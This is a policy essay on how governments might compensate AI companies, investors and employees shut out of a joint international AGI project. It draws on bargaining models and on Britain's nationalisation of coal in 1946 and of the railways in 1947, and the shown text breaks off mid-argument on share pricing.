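# Compensation, shares and contracts for AI firms left out of a joint international AI project

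## Why firms shut out of a joint AI project would fight, and what they can be offered

A joint international AI project is a single programme, run by several governments, to build the most capable AI systems, combined with a ban or tight limits on similar work outside it. No government has set one up yet. Researchers and AI executives have proposed several versions, usually modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide satellite network. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of this work today. A joint project would take in some of them and stop the rest from doing it. Can governments pay the companies they stop, and their investors, to accept the ban instead of fighting it?

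### What the ban would cover

The ban would cover frontier training, the training of the most capable models, which proposals usually define by a threshold of computing power. The research group Forethought gives an unusually concrete design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The draft treaty in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, sets the threshold at 10^27 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Above that threshold, a developer in a member country would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks that its model could not do much to automate AI research.

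Companies could carry on below the line, so an excluded firm would keep its existing models and customers, at least for a time. But it would lose the next generation of models, and probably its customers too as products built on the project's models improved.

Most of the case for a joint project depends on its having a monopoly, so it can't simply leave outside firms alone. Forethought wants the monopoly so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments, hold back or forbid hazardous uses, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Even one capable firm that refused to join would undermine the first of these aims, since any pause would let that firm take the lead. Forethought's support for the idea is tentative, and the drawbacks it lists include bureaucracy, less innovation and the concentration of power. Excluded firms would surely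 raise the same objections, some in good faith.

In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described three possible futures to his staff. One was the "Demis plan", named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which would merge the leading laboratories into one organisation modelled on CERN. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026), Altman seemed to prefer an international inspectorate, and OpenAI means to choose within a year which path to back. Others want governments to go further and take over the companies, as *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) demands.

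### Who loses, and how each can resist

The developers would lose the most, because their value rests largely on models they have not trained yet. They also have the most ways to fight back. They can lobby legislators before a law passes and sue afterwards. They can move their training to a country outside the agreement, though Forethought proposes cutting such countries out of AI-related trade. They can also hand over their model weights but withhold the know-how others would need to improve the models. Lawsuits have uncertain prospects in America, where the constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but judges have been more willing to order payment for property that officials seize than for a business that a new rule makes unprofitable.

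AI firms are already lobbying over a proposal much milder than a ban on training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Infobae reports that Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would shelter the three biggest laboratories from smaller competitors. Firms facing a training ban would have a far stronger motive to fight.

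Shareholders lose the future profits they paid for when they bought in. For years, the shareholders of AI firms were mainly founders, venture funds and large technology companies, but that is changing. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026) gives the amount as $81.3 billion, but it is an opinion column hostile to the company and a weak source for a figure. A sale of that size usually brings in pension funds and small savers, and politicians find it harder to impose losses on them than on a venture fund. Shareholders can also sue and press management to refuse a price it might otherwise accept.

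Employees who hold shares lose wealth and, in some cases, the work they came to do. They can resist by quitting, which a government can't overcome by statute. Forethought concedes that the best researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project, and counts on its international character to win them over. A project that acquired a laboratory's computers but not its staff would gain little.

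Lenders have financed data centres and chips, expecting AI revenue to repay the loans. If the joint project rents those data centres, a ban may cost lenders nothing. Otherwise they hold collateral that few others would use, and they can call in loans, sue, or charge the project more when it borrows.

Cloud and chip suppliers would lose orders. Day puts Anthropic's spending promises at about $900 billion, and even if the true number is well below that, other companies have planned around the income. Yet governments could win over suppliers more easily than the other losers, because the project would need chips too. Total demand for chips might even rise if the project paid, as Forethought wants, for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Suppliers' goodwill matters because one with a president's support could do a great deal to help or block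 a joint project. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after letting him go, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

### Four kinds of offer

The simplest offer is money, paid in cash or in government stock, which is tradable state debt with fixed interest. With stock, the treasury doesn't have to find the whole sum at once, and owners who don't want the stock can sell it. Either way, the owners give up their stake in AI. They get no share if the project later earns trillions, but they keep what they received if it fails.

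A government can instead give or sell excluded firms an equity stake, a share in the project's ownership and profit, so that former competitors gain from its success. Forethought would let companies buy such shares but would reserve the votes for countries. The project's governors might then keep prices low, or hold back a profitable model for safety reasons, and shareholders without votes could not stop them.

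Contracts pay a firm for work, such as training models or running and guarding data centres. Forethought's project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development. A contract, unlike cash, keeps a laboratory's staff together, but it offers nothing to a company that loses the bid.

Governments can also let a firm keep its brand and customers, selling products built on the project's models, if it gives up frontier training. The draft treaty allows something close to this, since a two-thirds vote could transfer the project's intellectual property to private companies, with the right to commercialise it. The value of this permission depends on what the project charges for access and who else gets it. An exclusive licence might be worth as much as the firm's old business, but one open to everybody would be worth far less.

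Compensation also has substitutes. In *Transition Policy*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares it with delay, partial implementation and grandfathering, which means exempting investments made before the law changed. He stresses how each affects the incentives of people who expect it. A company that expects full payment for data centres left idle by a ban has a reason to build more before the ban starts. Governments often grandfather existing buildings and cars when they introduce new building rules or vehicle standards. Grandfathering would work badly here, because exempting existing laboratories would leave almost nobody under the ban, but it could still cover models already on sale.

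### The least a firm will accept

A firm weighs an offer against what it expects from a fight. Let p be its chance of defeating the plan, V the value of its business if it does, F what the government would pay it if it lost, and L the cost of fighting. It accepts an offer C if

C ≥ pV + (1 − p)F − L

Take an invented firm that would have $900 billion if it won its fight (V) and a fallback payment of $200 billion if it lost (F), and would spend $10 billion on fighting (L). If its chance of winning (p) is 0.3, the sum is 270 + 140 − 10, so the firm settles for $400 billion or more. At p = 0.1 it is 90 + 180 − 10, or $260 billion. Each percentage point on p adds $7 billion to the price, which is (V − F)/100. A lobbying campaign that costs $1 billion and improves the odds by one point therefore returns seven times its cost, even for a firm that intends to settle. A government that writes generous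 terms for the losers into its statute also raises the price of any voluntary deal, because it increases the fallback payment.

The government has a limit of its own. Suppose the project is worth G to it and a fight costs it K. If it fights, it ends up with G − F when it wins and nothing when it loses, less K in either case. If it pays, it keeps G − C. It should therefore pay anything up to pG + (1 − p)F + K. Some price suits both sides whenever

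p(V − G) ≤ L + K

If the project is worth at least as much to the public as the business is worth to its owners, the left side is zero or negative and a deal is always possible. The table uses the same invented firm, with K = $10 billion and two values of G.

| Firm's chance of winning (p) | Least the firm accepts | Most the government pays if G = $1,500bn | Most the government pays if G = $600bn |
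|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $260bn | $340bn | $250bn |
| 0.3 | $400bn | $600bn | $330bn |
| 0.5 | $540bn | $860bn | $410bn |

In the last column, no deal is possible at any of these odds, and none should be made, because the public would give up more than it gained. The third column is puzzling because every row leaves room for a bargain, yet bargains of this kind often fail.

### Why a deal can fail when both sides would gain

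The two sides may fight because they disagree about the firm's chances of winning. A firm that puts its chances at 0.3 wants $400 billion, but a government that puts them at 0.1 will offer no more than $340 billion. They would have reached a deal if they had agreed on either estimate.

A deeper difficulty is that a government can break its promises. The Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain freely and bind themselves will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. Daron Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) asks why groups in power don't strike such bargains with the people who block beneficial reforms. His answer is that the state enforces private bargains, but no outside body enforces agreements the state makes, so whoever holds power next year can rewrite this year's agreement.

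For an AI firm, the problem would get worse with time. Once it hands over its weights and its researchers take other jobs, it has almost no chance of defeating the plan, and the government has much less reason to keep paying. In models of war and of coups, too, when power shifts quickly enough, the side about to weaken can't trust any division of the spoils and does better to fight early. The government also has reason to distrust the firm's investors, who could take the money and finance a new laboratory abroad. Constitutional courts soften Acemoglu's point, since governments do sometimes lose in them and pay, but a lawsuit over hundreds of billions of dollars is a slow remedy.

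In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the political version of Coase's claim in a laboratory. They found that players reached better joint outcomes when they had better means of commitment, even if those means were unequally shared. In *Buy-in for Buyouts*, Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023) asked American voters about a deal in which the coal industry closes its power plants in return for five years of payments, and a new government stops paying after two. Leaving aside neutral answers, 43 per cent approved of breaking the promise. In a parallel case about tax-preparation companies, exactly 50 per cent did. In the coal case, approval was highest among voters who supported the phase-out, who were also the most willing to make such a deal.

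These were invented scenarios about other industries, but the effect on price is easy to work out. If a firm sees an even chance that three of five equal instalments never arrive, it expects to receive 70 cents on the dollar, so a firm that wants $260 billion would demand about $371 billion. That is above the $340 billion limit of a government that means to pay in full. Immediate payment avoids the discount. Government bonds largely avoid it too, because a later government could stop paying only by defaulting on everyone who had bought them. Instalments are still common. Arel-Bundock and Pelc cite Alberta's promise of C$97 million a year for 14 years for the early closure of six coal-fired plants.

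Michael Trebilcock, a law professor at Toronto, is more hopeful. Almost every change of policy harms people who invested under the old rules, and in *Dealing with Losers* he treats whether and when to soften that harm as a central question of reform. His starkest example is the British abolition of slavery in 1833. Parliament voted £20 million to the slave owners, almost 40 per cent of the government's budget, and at first freed only children under six, with the rest to follow in stages. The enslaved people received no compensation. Many abolitionists accepted these terms, according to Trebilcock's *The political economy of policy transitions*, because plantation owners were strong in the House of Lords and the bill would otherwise have failed. He uses such cases against economists who think entrenched interests are almost immovable. His argument conflicts less with Acemoglu's than it seems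 to, because the planters sat in the legislature that voted the money. That gave them about as good a guarantee as losers from a reform can get, and few AI investors could expect the same.

Holdouts, owners who refuse terms that others accept in the hope of a better price, are a separate problem. When Canada opened its wine market to American competition after 1988, it paid growers $8,100 an acre to pull out poor vines, and over 70 per cent of British Columbia's vineyards agreed. The others carried on, which did no harm. But a project that needs a monopoly cannot leave any laboratory out. Once four of five have signed, the fifth can ask for nearly everything the project is worth, so each would like to sign last. Compulsory purchase removes that advantage but leads to a fight over the law and the price. Payment can also encourage holdouts in other industries by showing that obstruction gets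 them money.

Money alone won't satisfy some owners. A founder who believes his own company will build the safest AI, or who wants to be the one to build it, values the business far above its market price. No sensible figure can be put on V for him, and shares without votes offer the part of ownership he cares about least. His outside investors may be content with the same offer, so who controls the company's decision can matter as much as the amount offered.

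Finally, taxpayers may refuse to fund compensation, though voters do not reject buyouts on principle. In the surveys by Arel-Bundock and Pelc, 61 per cent of respondents backed a paid coal phase-out. The most common objection was that the industry did not deserve the money. Support rose by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale when the payment went to workers instead of companies. AI researchers with large shareholdings might get less sympathy than miners, but paying them would at least secure the know-how the project needs. Legislators can also reject buyouts even when delay costs more. In 1985 Republicans in Congress rejected a plan to buy American farmers out of their subsidies, at an estimated $51 billion over three years, and the old programme then cost $25.8 billion in the first year alone.

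Past cases are the evidence for how far any of this can be overcome. The questions for each case are whom the government paid and whom it left unpaid, who set the price and how, whether payment came as cash, stock, shares or work, what the recipients had to give up in return, and whether they then stopped fighting.

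## British coal, 1946: a tribunal sets one sum for a whole industry

At the start of 1947 the British government took over the country's coal companies and gave the National Coal Board, a public corporation, a near-complete monopoly on mining, so the former owners could not open new pits to compete with it. Firms shut out of a joint AI project would be in much the same position, so it matters how the government paid the coal owners and why they resisted so little.

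### The industry and its owners in 1945

British coal had been in decline for twenty years. Emanuel Shinwell, Labour's minister of fuel and power, gave the figures in the debate on his nationalisation bill (Hansard, *House of Commons*, 1946). In 1924 Britain had 2,718 working pits, 1,172,000 miners and an output of 267 million tons. By 1945 it had 1,634 pits, 694,000 miners and an output of 174 million tons. Lord Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that Britain had lost its export trade of 70 million tons a year, and that its miners had fallen well behind those of the Ruhr, Holland and Poland in output per shift (Hansard, 1946).

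The industry also had too many owners, as their own spokesman admitted. Jowitt counted between 850 and 900 undertakings, while The Spectator's *The Coalowners' Trust* (1945) put the number at 746. A government commission had spent the 1930s trying to merge them. Its chairman reported that for every voluntary merger that went through, two or three broke down over values or personalities. The commission never completed a compulsory merger. Owners disagreed about the relative value of their pits, and did so again after nationalisation.

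The state already owned the coal itself. Landowners had charged colliery companies a royalty on the coal beneath their estates, and in 1938 a Conservative government legislated to buy these rights. Time's *The Commons* gave the price as $330 million, roughly £66 million at the exchange rate then, with the purchase set for July 1942. Sharing out the money took until October 1945. *The Nationalisation of Mining Royalties* (Horatio, 1946), an article in a socialist monthly, quoted newspaper figures: six owners received more than £1 million each, over 11,000 claimants received less than £1,000, and more than 2,400 received nothing. The government had already bought out a whole class of owners for one total and divided it afterwards. Having done this themselves, the Conservatives could hardly object in principle to public ownership of coal.

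The companies kept their pits through the Second World War but ran them under government control. In October 1943 Winston Churchill, the Conservative prime minister of the wartime coalition, promised that control would last until Parliament decided the industry's future, so the end of the war would not restore the owners' old freedom. His opponents reminded him of this promise in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Coal Industry Nationalisation Bill*.

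The mine owners tried to act before the government did. In January 1945 their trade body, the Mining Association, published a plan by its chairman, Robert Foot. Companies would stay private, but every colliery with more than thirty men underground would bind itself to obey a central board chosen by the owners. The Spectator thought Foot had proved the case for unifying the industry, but that no government could hand such power to one interest group. On 19 July, after the general election but before the result was declared, the association accepted a Conservative plan that kept private enterprise, according to *Govt.'s Plan Accepted*, a cable in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers.

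Labour won with a majority of nearly 150 seats, and the owners changed course within weeks. The Northern Advocate's *Coal Mine Control* (1945) reported that by 21 August the Lancashire and Cheshire owners had offered to help the new government make the transfer smooth. The Spectator's *Winter Coal* (1945) reported that Shinwell promised fair treatment and no haggling over the cost. The owners were giving in more than agreeing, and there were shouts of "No" when Shinwell told the Commons in January 1946 that the Mining Association had accepted the principle of nationalisation.

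### How the tribunal valued the industry

The two sides still haggled over compensation. In a memorandum to other ministers, the Ministry of Fuel and Power reported difficulties and proposed sending the question to arbitration and holding the bill back until the arbitrators had finished. The government agreed to arbitration but did not hold back the bill. Jowitt negotiated an agreement with the Mining Association and suggested three arbitrators: Lord Greene, the Master of the Rolls and one of the country's most senior judges; Lord Justice Cohen; and Sir Harold Howitt, a leading accountant. Both sides thus settled on the arbitrators and their terms before either knew the sum, and the *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* then made the award binding.

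The arbitrators had to set a single sum as fair compensation for the whole industry. Papers Past's *Nationalisation Bill* reported that they could not increase it to make up for the sale being compulsory or to cover the cost of sharing out the money.

The usual way to value such a business is to multiply its net maintainable revenue, the yearly profit it could be expected to go on earning, by a number of years' purchase:

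value = net maintainable revenue × years' purchase

The multiplier reflects the return a buyer would demand. Someone who wants 10 per cent a year will pay ten times a profit that lasts for ever, and someone content with 8 per cent will pay 12.5 times. A mine eventually runs out of coal, which lowers the figure. If profits last T years and the buyer wants a return of r, the multiplier is

years' purchase = (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

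At 10 per cent over twenty years, the multiplier is about 8.5. Disputes over such valuations are mostly about the profit forecast and the multiplier. Many AI developers have never made a profit, so there is no obvious figure to multiply.

The tribunal sat for six weeks and awarded £164,660,000, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *State Ownership* (1946). That sum could be eight times a yearly profit of £20.6 million, ten times £16.5 million, or twelve times £13.7 million. In October 1946 a Conservative MP, Keeling, asked which figures the tribunal had used. Hansard (1946) records Shinwell's reply that neither the Act nor the terms of reference required the tribunal to state anything but the total, and that it had given him no other figures.

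This silence made the award hard to attack. An owner could not appeal against a profit forecast he had never seen, and a Labour MP could not show that the multiplier was too high. It also left each side free to believe what it liked about the price. When Labour members complained in 1949 that the owners had received too much, nobody could cite the calculation in reply. The Speaker and his deputy ruled the complaint out of order because Parliament had already settled the matter.

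### Dividing the sum

The £164.66 million covered only what the Act called "coal industry value", broadly the pits and their mining equipment. The Act defined this category using the accounts that had been used to set miners' pay in each coalfield before the war. Those accounts included figures for mining as a whole, so the tribunal could set a single value for it. The companies' other businesses had no common accounts of this kind.

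A Central Valuation Board divided the sum among 21 districts. Inside each district, a District Valuation Board then estimated what each company's property would have fetched on the open market on 1 January 1947, between a willing buyer and a willing seller, had the Act never existed. The board then scaled these estimates up or down to match the district's allotment. A company's payment was

(its colliery valuation ÷ all colliery valuations in the district) × the district's share + the value of its other property

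Suppose a district received £10 million but the board valued its collieries at £12.5 million in total. A colliery valued at £1 million would receive £800,000. If its owners persuaded the board to value it higher, the extra money would come from the other companies in the district, not from the government.

Companies could contest their valuations at several stages. According to Hansard (1950), the district board sent out a draft valuation, heard any party that asked for a hearing, and then issued its decision. Either side could appeal to an independent referee, whose decision was final. The courts had almost no role, though an owner had six weeks after a district's valuations were complete to complain to the High Court that officials had broken the procedure. After that, no lawsuit could reopen the figures.

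Subsidiary property included coke ovens, brickworks, houses and farms. Some of it, such as the coke ovens, passed to the Coal Board automatically. For houses and farms, either the Board or the owner could insist on the transfer, so the state could not take the valuable part of a business and leave its owner with the rest. The district boards valued each piece of property separately, without scaling the values to a fixed total, so the government bore the risk of a high figure. Jowitt had warned that the total might be half the sum for the collieries or more, and it came to £126,647,806, or 77 per cent of that sum.

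The Act also dealt with the long wait between Labour's victory and the takeover. Owners who expect to lose a business have little reason to invest in it and some reason to strip its assets. The government therefore refunded in cash any capital spending since 1 August 1945 that the minister had approved, and deducted the refund from the valuation so that nobody was paid twice. Requiring approval also limited the risk that owners would overspend at public expense. The Board could reject contracts made after that date if they were unnecessary or reckless, though the other party could go to arbitration.

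### Seven years of payments

Ministers at first hoped to settle most claims within two years. But Hugh Gaitskell, who had succeeded Shinwell, told MPs that the Central Valuation Board had not divided the money among the districts until February 1949, more than two and a half years after the award, because the district associations had argued at length over their shares (Hansard, 1949). The companies had still not received their shares of the money.

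MPs disagreed about whom to blame for the delays. William Blyton, a Labour member for a mining seat, said the owners were now fighting each other instead of the miners and were listing old plant down to the last nut and bolt. Peter Roberts, a Conservative and a managing director in the industry, blamed the ministry. He reckoned that about 90 per cent of companies were still waiting for officials to define their "compensation unit", the bundle of property to be valued. The regulations set deadlines for the owners but none for the ministry or the valuation boards. Both men had a point, since the owners' quarrels had delayed the division among districts and the ministry was delaying the next stage. Alfred Robens, Gaitskell's deputy and later the Coal Board's chairman, added that the longest inventory ran to 250,000 sheets and that only the people running the mines could check it.

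Nobody involved had much reason to hurry. The ministry paid most of the owners' valuation costs, directors kept their posts while their companies waited, and the claims earned interest. For the first two years companies could instead draw "revenue payments" equal to half their recent yearly profit, with a minimum of fourpence a ton. In 1949 Parliament passed a second act to continue these payments at a third of profit, as an advance on the interest due. By January 1954 the payments and interest totalled £46.8 million, according to Hansard (1954).

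The owners received the capital much more slowly. The table gives the yearly payments from Hansard (1953), which evidently exclude the revenue payments. The last column compares the running total with the £292.0 million the owners eventually received.

| Year to 31 March | Paid (£m) | Running total (£m) | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 0.3 | 0.3 | under 1% |
| 1948 | 0.2 | 0.4 | under 1% |
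| 1949 | 23.7 | 24.1 | 8% |
| 1950 | 10.7 | 34.8 | 12% |
| 1951 | 52.2 | 87.0 | 30% |
| 1952 | 53.5 | 140.5 | 48% |
| 1953 | 51.2 | 191.7 | 66% |
| 1954 (to 30 November 1953) | 12.0 | 203.7 | 70% |

In February 1954, seven years after the takeover, valuers had finished assessing subsidiary property in only six of the 21 districts. The process cost about £6.5 million, of which £4.5 million went on the former owners' expenses, according to Hansard (1957). The total cost was about 2 per cent of the compensation, so the delay was a bigger drawback than the expense. Robens told MPs in 1949 that the government had been right to avoid this method in its later nationalisations.

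Hansard's *Nationalisation Compensation* lists the parts of the £292.0 million as the tribunal's sum, the £126.6 million for subsidiary property and £0.7 million for companies left with higher overheads after losing part of their business. In Hansard (1973), a minister gave the compensation as £388 million, but this was the amount the Coal Board was deemed to have borrowed from the government to pay for it, and he gave no breakdown. The Act also made the Board repay other costs, including interim income, refunds of capital spending and the stock issued earlier to buy out the royalty owners. These probably account for the extra £96 million, though the debt can't have included the full amounts of both the royalty purchase and the interim income, which total about £113 million.

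Owners received most of the payment in government stock. The Treasury had to issue enough stock for its market value on the day to equal the sum due. Owners received cash only for certain items, such as stocks of coal and stores. A company could pass its government stock on to its shareholders and lenders, who were then free to sell it. But unless it was winding up, the company itself could sell the stock only to pay other creditors or to raise money its business needed. Jowitt explained that the government had several industries to buy and did not want compensation money to flood the market.

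Until the stock arrived, investors had only a claim under an Act of Parliament, which a later government could have gone back on more easily. Willie Gallacher, a Communist MP, asked in 1949 whether a new government might cancel the £164 million if the process dragged on long enough. Robens laughed this off, and the Conservative government elected in 1951 went on paying. Few former owners can have worried much, since the likely alternative to Labour was the Conservatives, who had defended them. An AI company waiting seven years for its money might face a much less friendly new government.

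### Why the owners gave in

The owners gave in before the price was set, so the price can't explain why they did. The Lancashire and Cheshire association offered its help in August 1945, almost a year before the tribunal reported. By then the owners had a promise of fair treatment. Neutral arbitrators and agreed terms later gave that promise some substance, so the owners had more to gain by arguing over the valuation than by fighting the bill.

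The election probably mattered most. In July the Mining Association still backed a plan that left the companies in private hands. By August the government had changed, though the pits had not. Labour had campaigned on nationalisation and now had the votes to pass it. The Conservatives opposed the bill in the Commons, where Anthony Eden warned that a monopoly would fleece consumers, according to Papers Past. But in the House of Lords, where they had enough votes to obstruct the bill, Lord Swinton accepted its principle for the opposition while doubting its wisdom. The owners' chance of victory, p in the earlier formula, had fallen close to zero, and with compensation on offer either way, they had little to gain from a long campaign.

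Wartime control made it easier for the owners to give up their mines, because they had not run their businesses freely for years. History Today's *Coal Industry Comes Under Public Ownership in Britain* argues that wartime control had also prepared the public for state ownership.

Poor prospects weakened the owners further. Shinwell told MPs that the remaining coal in Cumberland lay under the sea and that the deep pits Lancashire needed were a risk only the state could take. He was arguing for his bill and may have exaggerated, but Foot's plan also conceded the need for drastic reorganisation, and the government was ready to lend the Coal Board up to £150 million in its first five years. Owners who expected to invest on that scale had good reason to take a buyout instead.

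Not every company was in decline. Some had good coking coal, and the prosperous districts had been subsidising the high-cost ones through a wartime fund. Those owners had more to lose, but because the single total was divided according to local valuations, they could seek a larger share of it instead of fighting the government. None of these conditions can be assumed for AI firms, whose investors paid for growth and whose governments have not won elections on a promise to take them over.

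### The complaint from the left and the Coal Board's debt

Many on Labour's left thought the owners had done too well. Blyton said in 1949 that his party had paid too much, even for pits that closed as uneconomic, and that the payments had embittered the miners. Gallacher claimed the owners were better off than if they had kept their "semi-bankrupt industry". Horatio, writing about the royalties, thought that compensation left the same capitalists in place, but that nationalisation without it would not serve the public either. But New Zealand's mines minister, who was planning a similar purchase, thought Britain had made a reasonably good bargain, according to Papers Past's *Coal Policy*.

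Even without the tribunal's figures, the price can be roughly checked against profits. Gaitskell expected revenue payments of one third of past profits to come to about £8 million in 1949, which puts the companies' recent profits at about £24 million a year. The final £292 million was about twelve times that. A buyer wanting an 8 per cent return would have paid £300 million for that income, and one wanting 10 per cent would have paid £240 million. The calculation is crude, because companies could choose their better years as the benchmark and the £292 million included stores and unsold coal. It suggests the price was fair or somewhat generous if profits would have held up, but too high if private owners faced falling output and heavy investment, as Shinwell insisted they did.

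The owners' income still fell, from a risky £24 million a year to a safe £8 million. Gaitskell chose one third because it roughly matched the interest they would earn on their compensation.

The Coal Board, not the taxpayer, had to meet the cost of compensation. The Act required it to cover its outgoings, including its payments to the government for the compensation, on an average of good and bad years. At an illustrative 3 per cent, interest on £388 million would be £11.6 million a year, or about one shilling and fourpence for every ton mined in 1945. In the 1949 debate Colonel Lancaster, a Conservative, asked Labour supporters to stop blaming compensation for the Board's losses, since the owners had not yet received any of the tribunal's sum. Gaitskell corrected him, saying that the Board had already made revenue payments larger than the eventual interest charge. Blyton then insisted that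 the interest was a heavy burden on the Board's accounts and that Labour members were entitled to mention it. A private coal company could have cut its dividend in a bad year, but the Board owed interest whatever the price of coal and had to find the money from customers or savings in the pits.

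## British railways, 1947: shareholders paid at the market price

Many coal companies were still waiting for part of their money seven years after the state took their pits. For the railways, the Labour government paid owners the recent London Stock Exchange prices of their securities instead of using valuers. It published most of those prices before Parliament saw the bill.

Under the Transport Act 1947, a new public corporation, the British Transport Commission, took over four main-line railway companies on 1 January 1948: the Great Western, the Southern, the London Midland and Scottish (LMS), and the London and North Eastern (LNER). It also took over canals, much of the road haulage trade and the London Passenger Transport Board, which ran the capital's Underground and buses.

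### Six days in November

Alfred Barnes, the transport minister, announced the pricing rule on 18 November 1946 (Hansard, 1946). For each security, officials averaged the Stock Exchange quotations for 1 November and 4 to 8 November 1946. They also averaged the mid-month quotations from February to July 1945, mostly before Labour won the general election. The owner received the higher of the two averages. If a railway or canal security had no quotation on those six November days, the parties could go to arbitration, and the arbitrator had to consider the prices of comparable securities. Owners of all other securities could not appeal or take their case to a tribunal.

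Barnes's price list showed how differently investors valued the companies' securities. For each £100 of face value, the government would pay £142 7s 6d for the Great Western's 5 per cent debentures (long-term loans to the company), £29 10s for LMS ordinary shares, and £3 12s 6d for the LNER's deferred ordinary shares, which had not paid a dividend in twenty years.

Owners received government-guaranteed British Transport Stock, priced in the same way as the coal companies' stock. Unlike the coal companies, they could sell it freely and at once. The stock paid 3 per cent a year and was due for repayment between 1978 and 1988. According to Hansard (1966), the government issued £927,313,593 of it for the railways, excluding London Transport. This is slightly more than the £908 million ministers had quoted in debate, probably because the issued total included some smaller undertakings.

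Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told MPs in December 1946 that he had rejected the coal method because nobody could estimate the railways' net maintainable revenue without first deciding how much competition they would face from road transport (Hansard, 1946). With unrestricted competition, he said, the railways would soon be bankrupt. Douglas Jay, a Labour MP, later added that a tribunal would have to predict the next general election and then the winner's transport policy. An arbitrator valuing an AI company would face much the same problem, because the company's profits would depend on what governments would otherwise have let it build.

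The market method worked only for businesses whose shares were traded. Few road hauliers had such shares, so the bill offered them the replacement cost of their vehicles less depreciation, plus two to five years' profit. W. S. Morrison, who put the Conservative case on compensation, described a man with seven lorries and a yearly profit of £1,747. He expected the man to receive £9,775, which would bring in £244 a year at 2½ per cent. Unlike the railway shareholders, the haulier would also lose his job.

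### The same capital, a smaller income

The market-price rule preserved the value of a holding on the chosen dates, but it didn't preserve the income. If an old security paid a yearly return of y on its market price, and the new stock paid i, the holder's loss was

share of income lost = 1 − i / y

Investors had wanted a higher return from risky shares than from safe loans, so the owners of the riskiest securities lost the largest proportion of their income. The table applies the formula to three securities, assuming that the Treasury issued the new stock at face value.

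| Security, per £100 of face value | Old yearly income | Price paid | New income at 3% | Income lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS 4% debenture | £4.00 | £118.69 | £3.56 | 11% |
| LMS 4% preference | £4.00 | £85.44 | £2.56 | 36% |
| Southern preferred ordinary | £5.00 | £77.63 | £2.33 | 53% |

During the debates both sides assumed that the new stock would pay 2½ per cent. On that basis Morrison calculated that the yearly income from the four main companies would fall from £41.5 million to £22.7 million, a cut of 45 per cent. But the stock paid 3 per cent, evidently because interest rates rose before it was issued. On £927 million that is £27.8 million a year, about a third less than the £41.5 million of 1945.

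The size of the loss also depends on the years chosen for comparison. Sir Waldron Smithers, a Conservative MP, used the wartime control agreement, which paid the main-line companies and London Transport £43 million a year. According to Hansard (1946), he put the annual interest on their compensation at £25.48 million, at a rate of 2½ per cent. At 3 per cent it would be £30.6 million, 29 per cent less than the wartime payment. The official comparison in Hansard (1960) covers longer periods. Former railway stockholders received £308 million in interest from 1948 to 1958, against £389 million in interest and dividends from 1929 to 1939. The drop is only about a fifth because the earlier period included the Depression, when several classes of share paid nothing.

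These figures do not allow for inflation, which steadily reduced what a fixed 3 per cent could buy. Smithers also warned that the new stock would lose value once interest rates recovered, and it did. Yields on long-term government debt reached about 5 per cent in the late 1950s, and at that yield a 3 per cent stock with thirty years to run sells for about £69 per £100 of face value. Owners who kept their stock therefore lost heavily, though not because of the prices chosen in 1946. Owners who sold straight away avoided these losses.

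Dalton did not dispute that income would fall. He said the same capital naturally earned less because the old shares could stop paying at any time and the new stock could not, and he listed the dividends that the companies had missed. Anyone who wanted a higher return, he argued, could sell the stock and buy something riskier, and elderly holders could buy an annuity. In theory he was right, since a former shareholder could buy another share with similar risk and return. But many owners had never thought of themselves as taking risks. Smithers quoted a retired country doctor whose £11,000 of savings had brought in £435 a year, and who now expected to lose nearly half of that income.

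### Why the stockholders called it confiscation

The first reaction was mild. Dalton read out press comment from the days after Barnes's announcement, including the Financial Times's report that most MPs seemed to think the terms "fair, if not generous". He was quoting selectively, and Brendan Bracken, a Conservative with links to the paper, kept telling him to read on. Opposition hardened over the following weeks.

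Railway stockholders were already organised by 1935, when The Spectator's *Railways and the Investor* reported on the third annual meeting of the British Railway Stockholders' Union. The Union's chairman complained of the "very large sums" that investors had lost. He measured the losses against the "standard revenue" in the Railways Act 1921, a yearly target of about £50 million that the companies never reached. The Union later sent out a circular urging holders to combine against nationalisation (Museum Wales, *Circular letter*).

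In Parliament, the Conservatives first objected that the buyer was setting the price. Morrison said no previous government had asked the Commons to act as both purchaser and valuer in a public bill. When Labour members replied that the Stock Exchange was the valuer, he pointed out that the exchange's own council had rejected the idea. Hansard records that in spring 1947 the opposition proposed a tribunal of a judge, an accountant and a businessman. It would have considered future revenue and the companies' assets, and used Stock Exchange prices only for securities it could not value from their income.

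They also argued that a share price reflects what a few sellers will take for small parcels, so it is a poor guide to the price of a whole company. Morrison's example was Short Brothers, an aircraft maker that the government had taken over during the war. The Treasury offered the market price of 29s 3d a share, but an arbitrator valued the business as a whole and awarded 41s 9d, 43 per cent more. The same premium on the railways would have raised the bill from £908 million to about £1,300 million. One wartime aircraft firm is weak evidence for such a premium, but buyers usually have to pay above the market price for control of a company.

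A harder problem was that fear of nationalisation had already affected the prices. Suppose investors put the chance of nationalisation at q, expect compensation of C if it happens, and think a share is worth E if the company stays private. The share should trade at

price = qC + (1 − q)E

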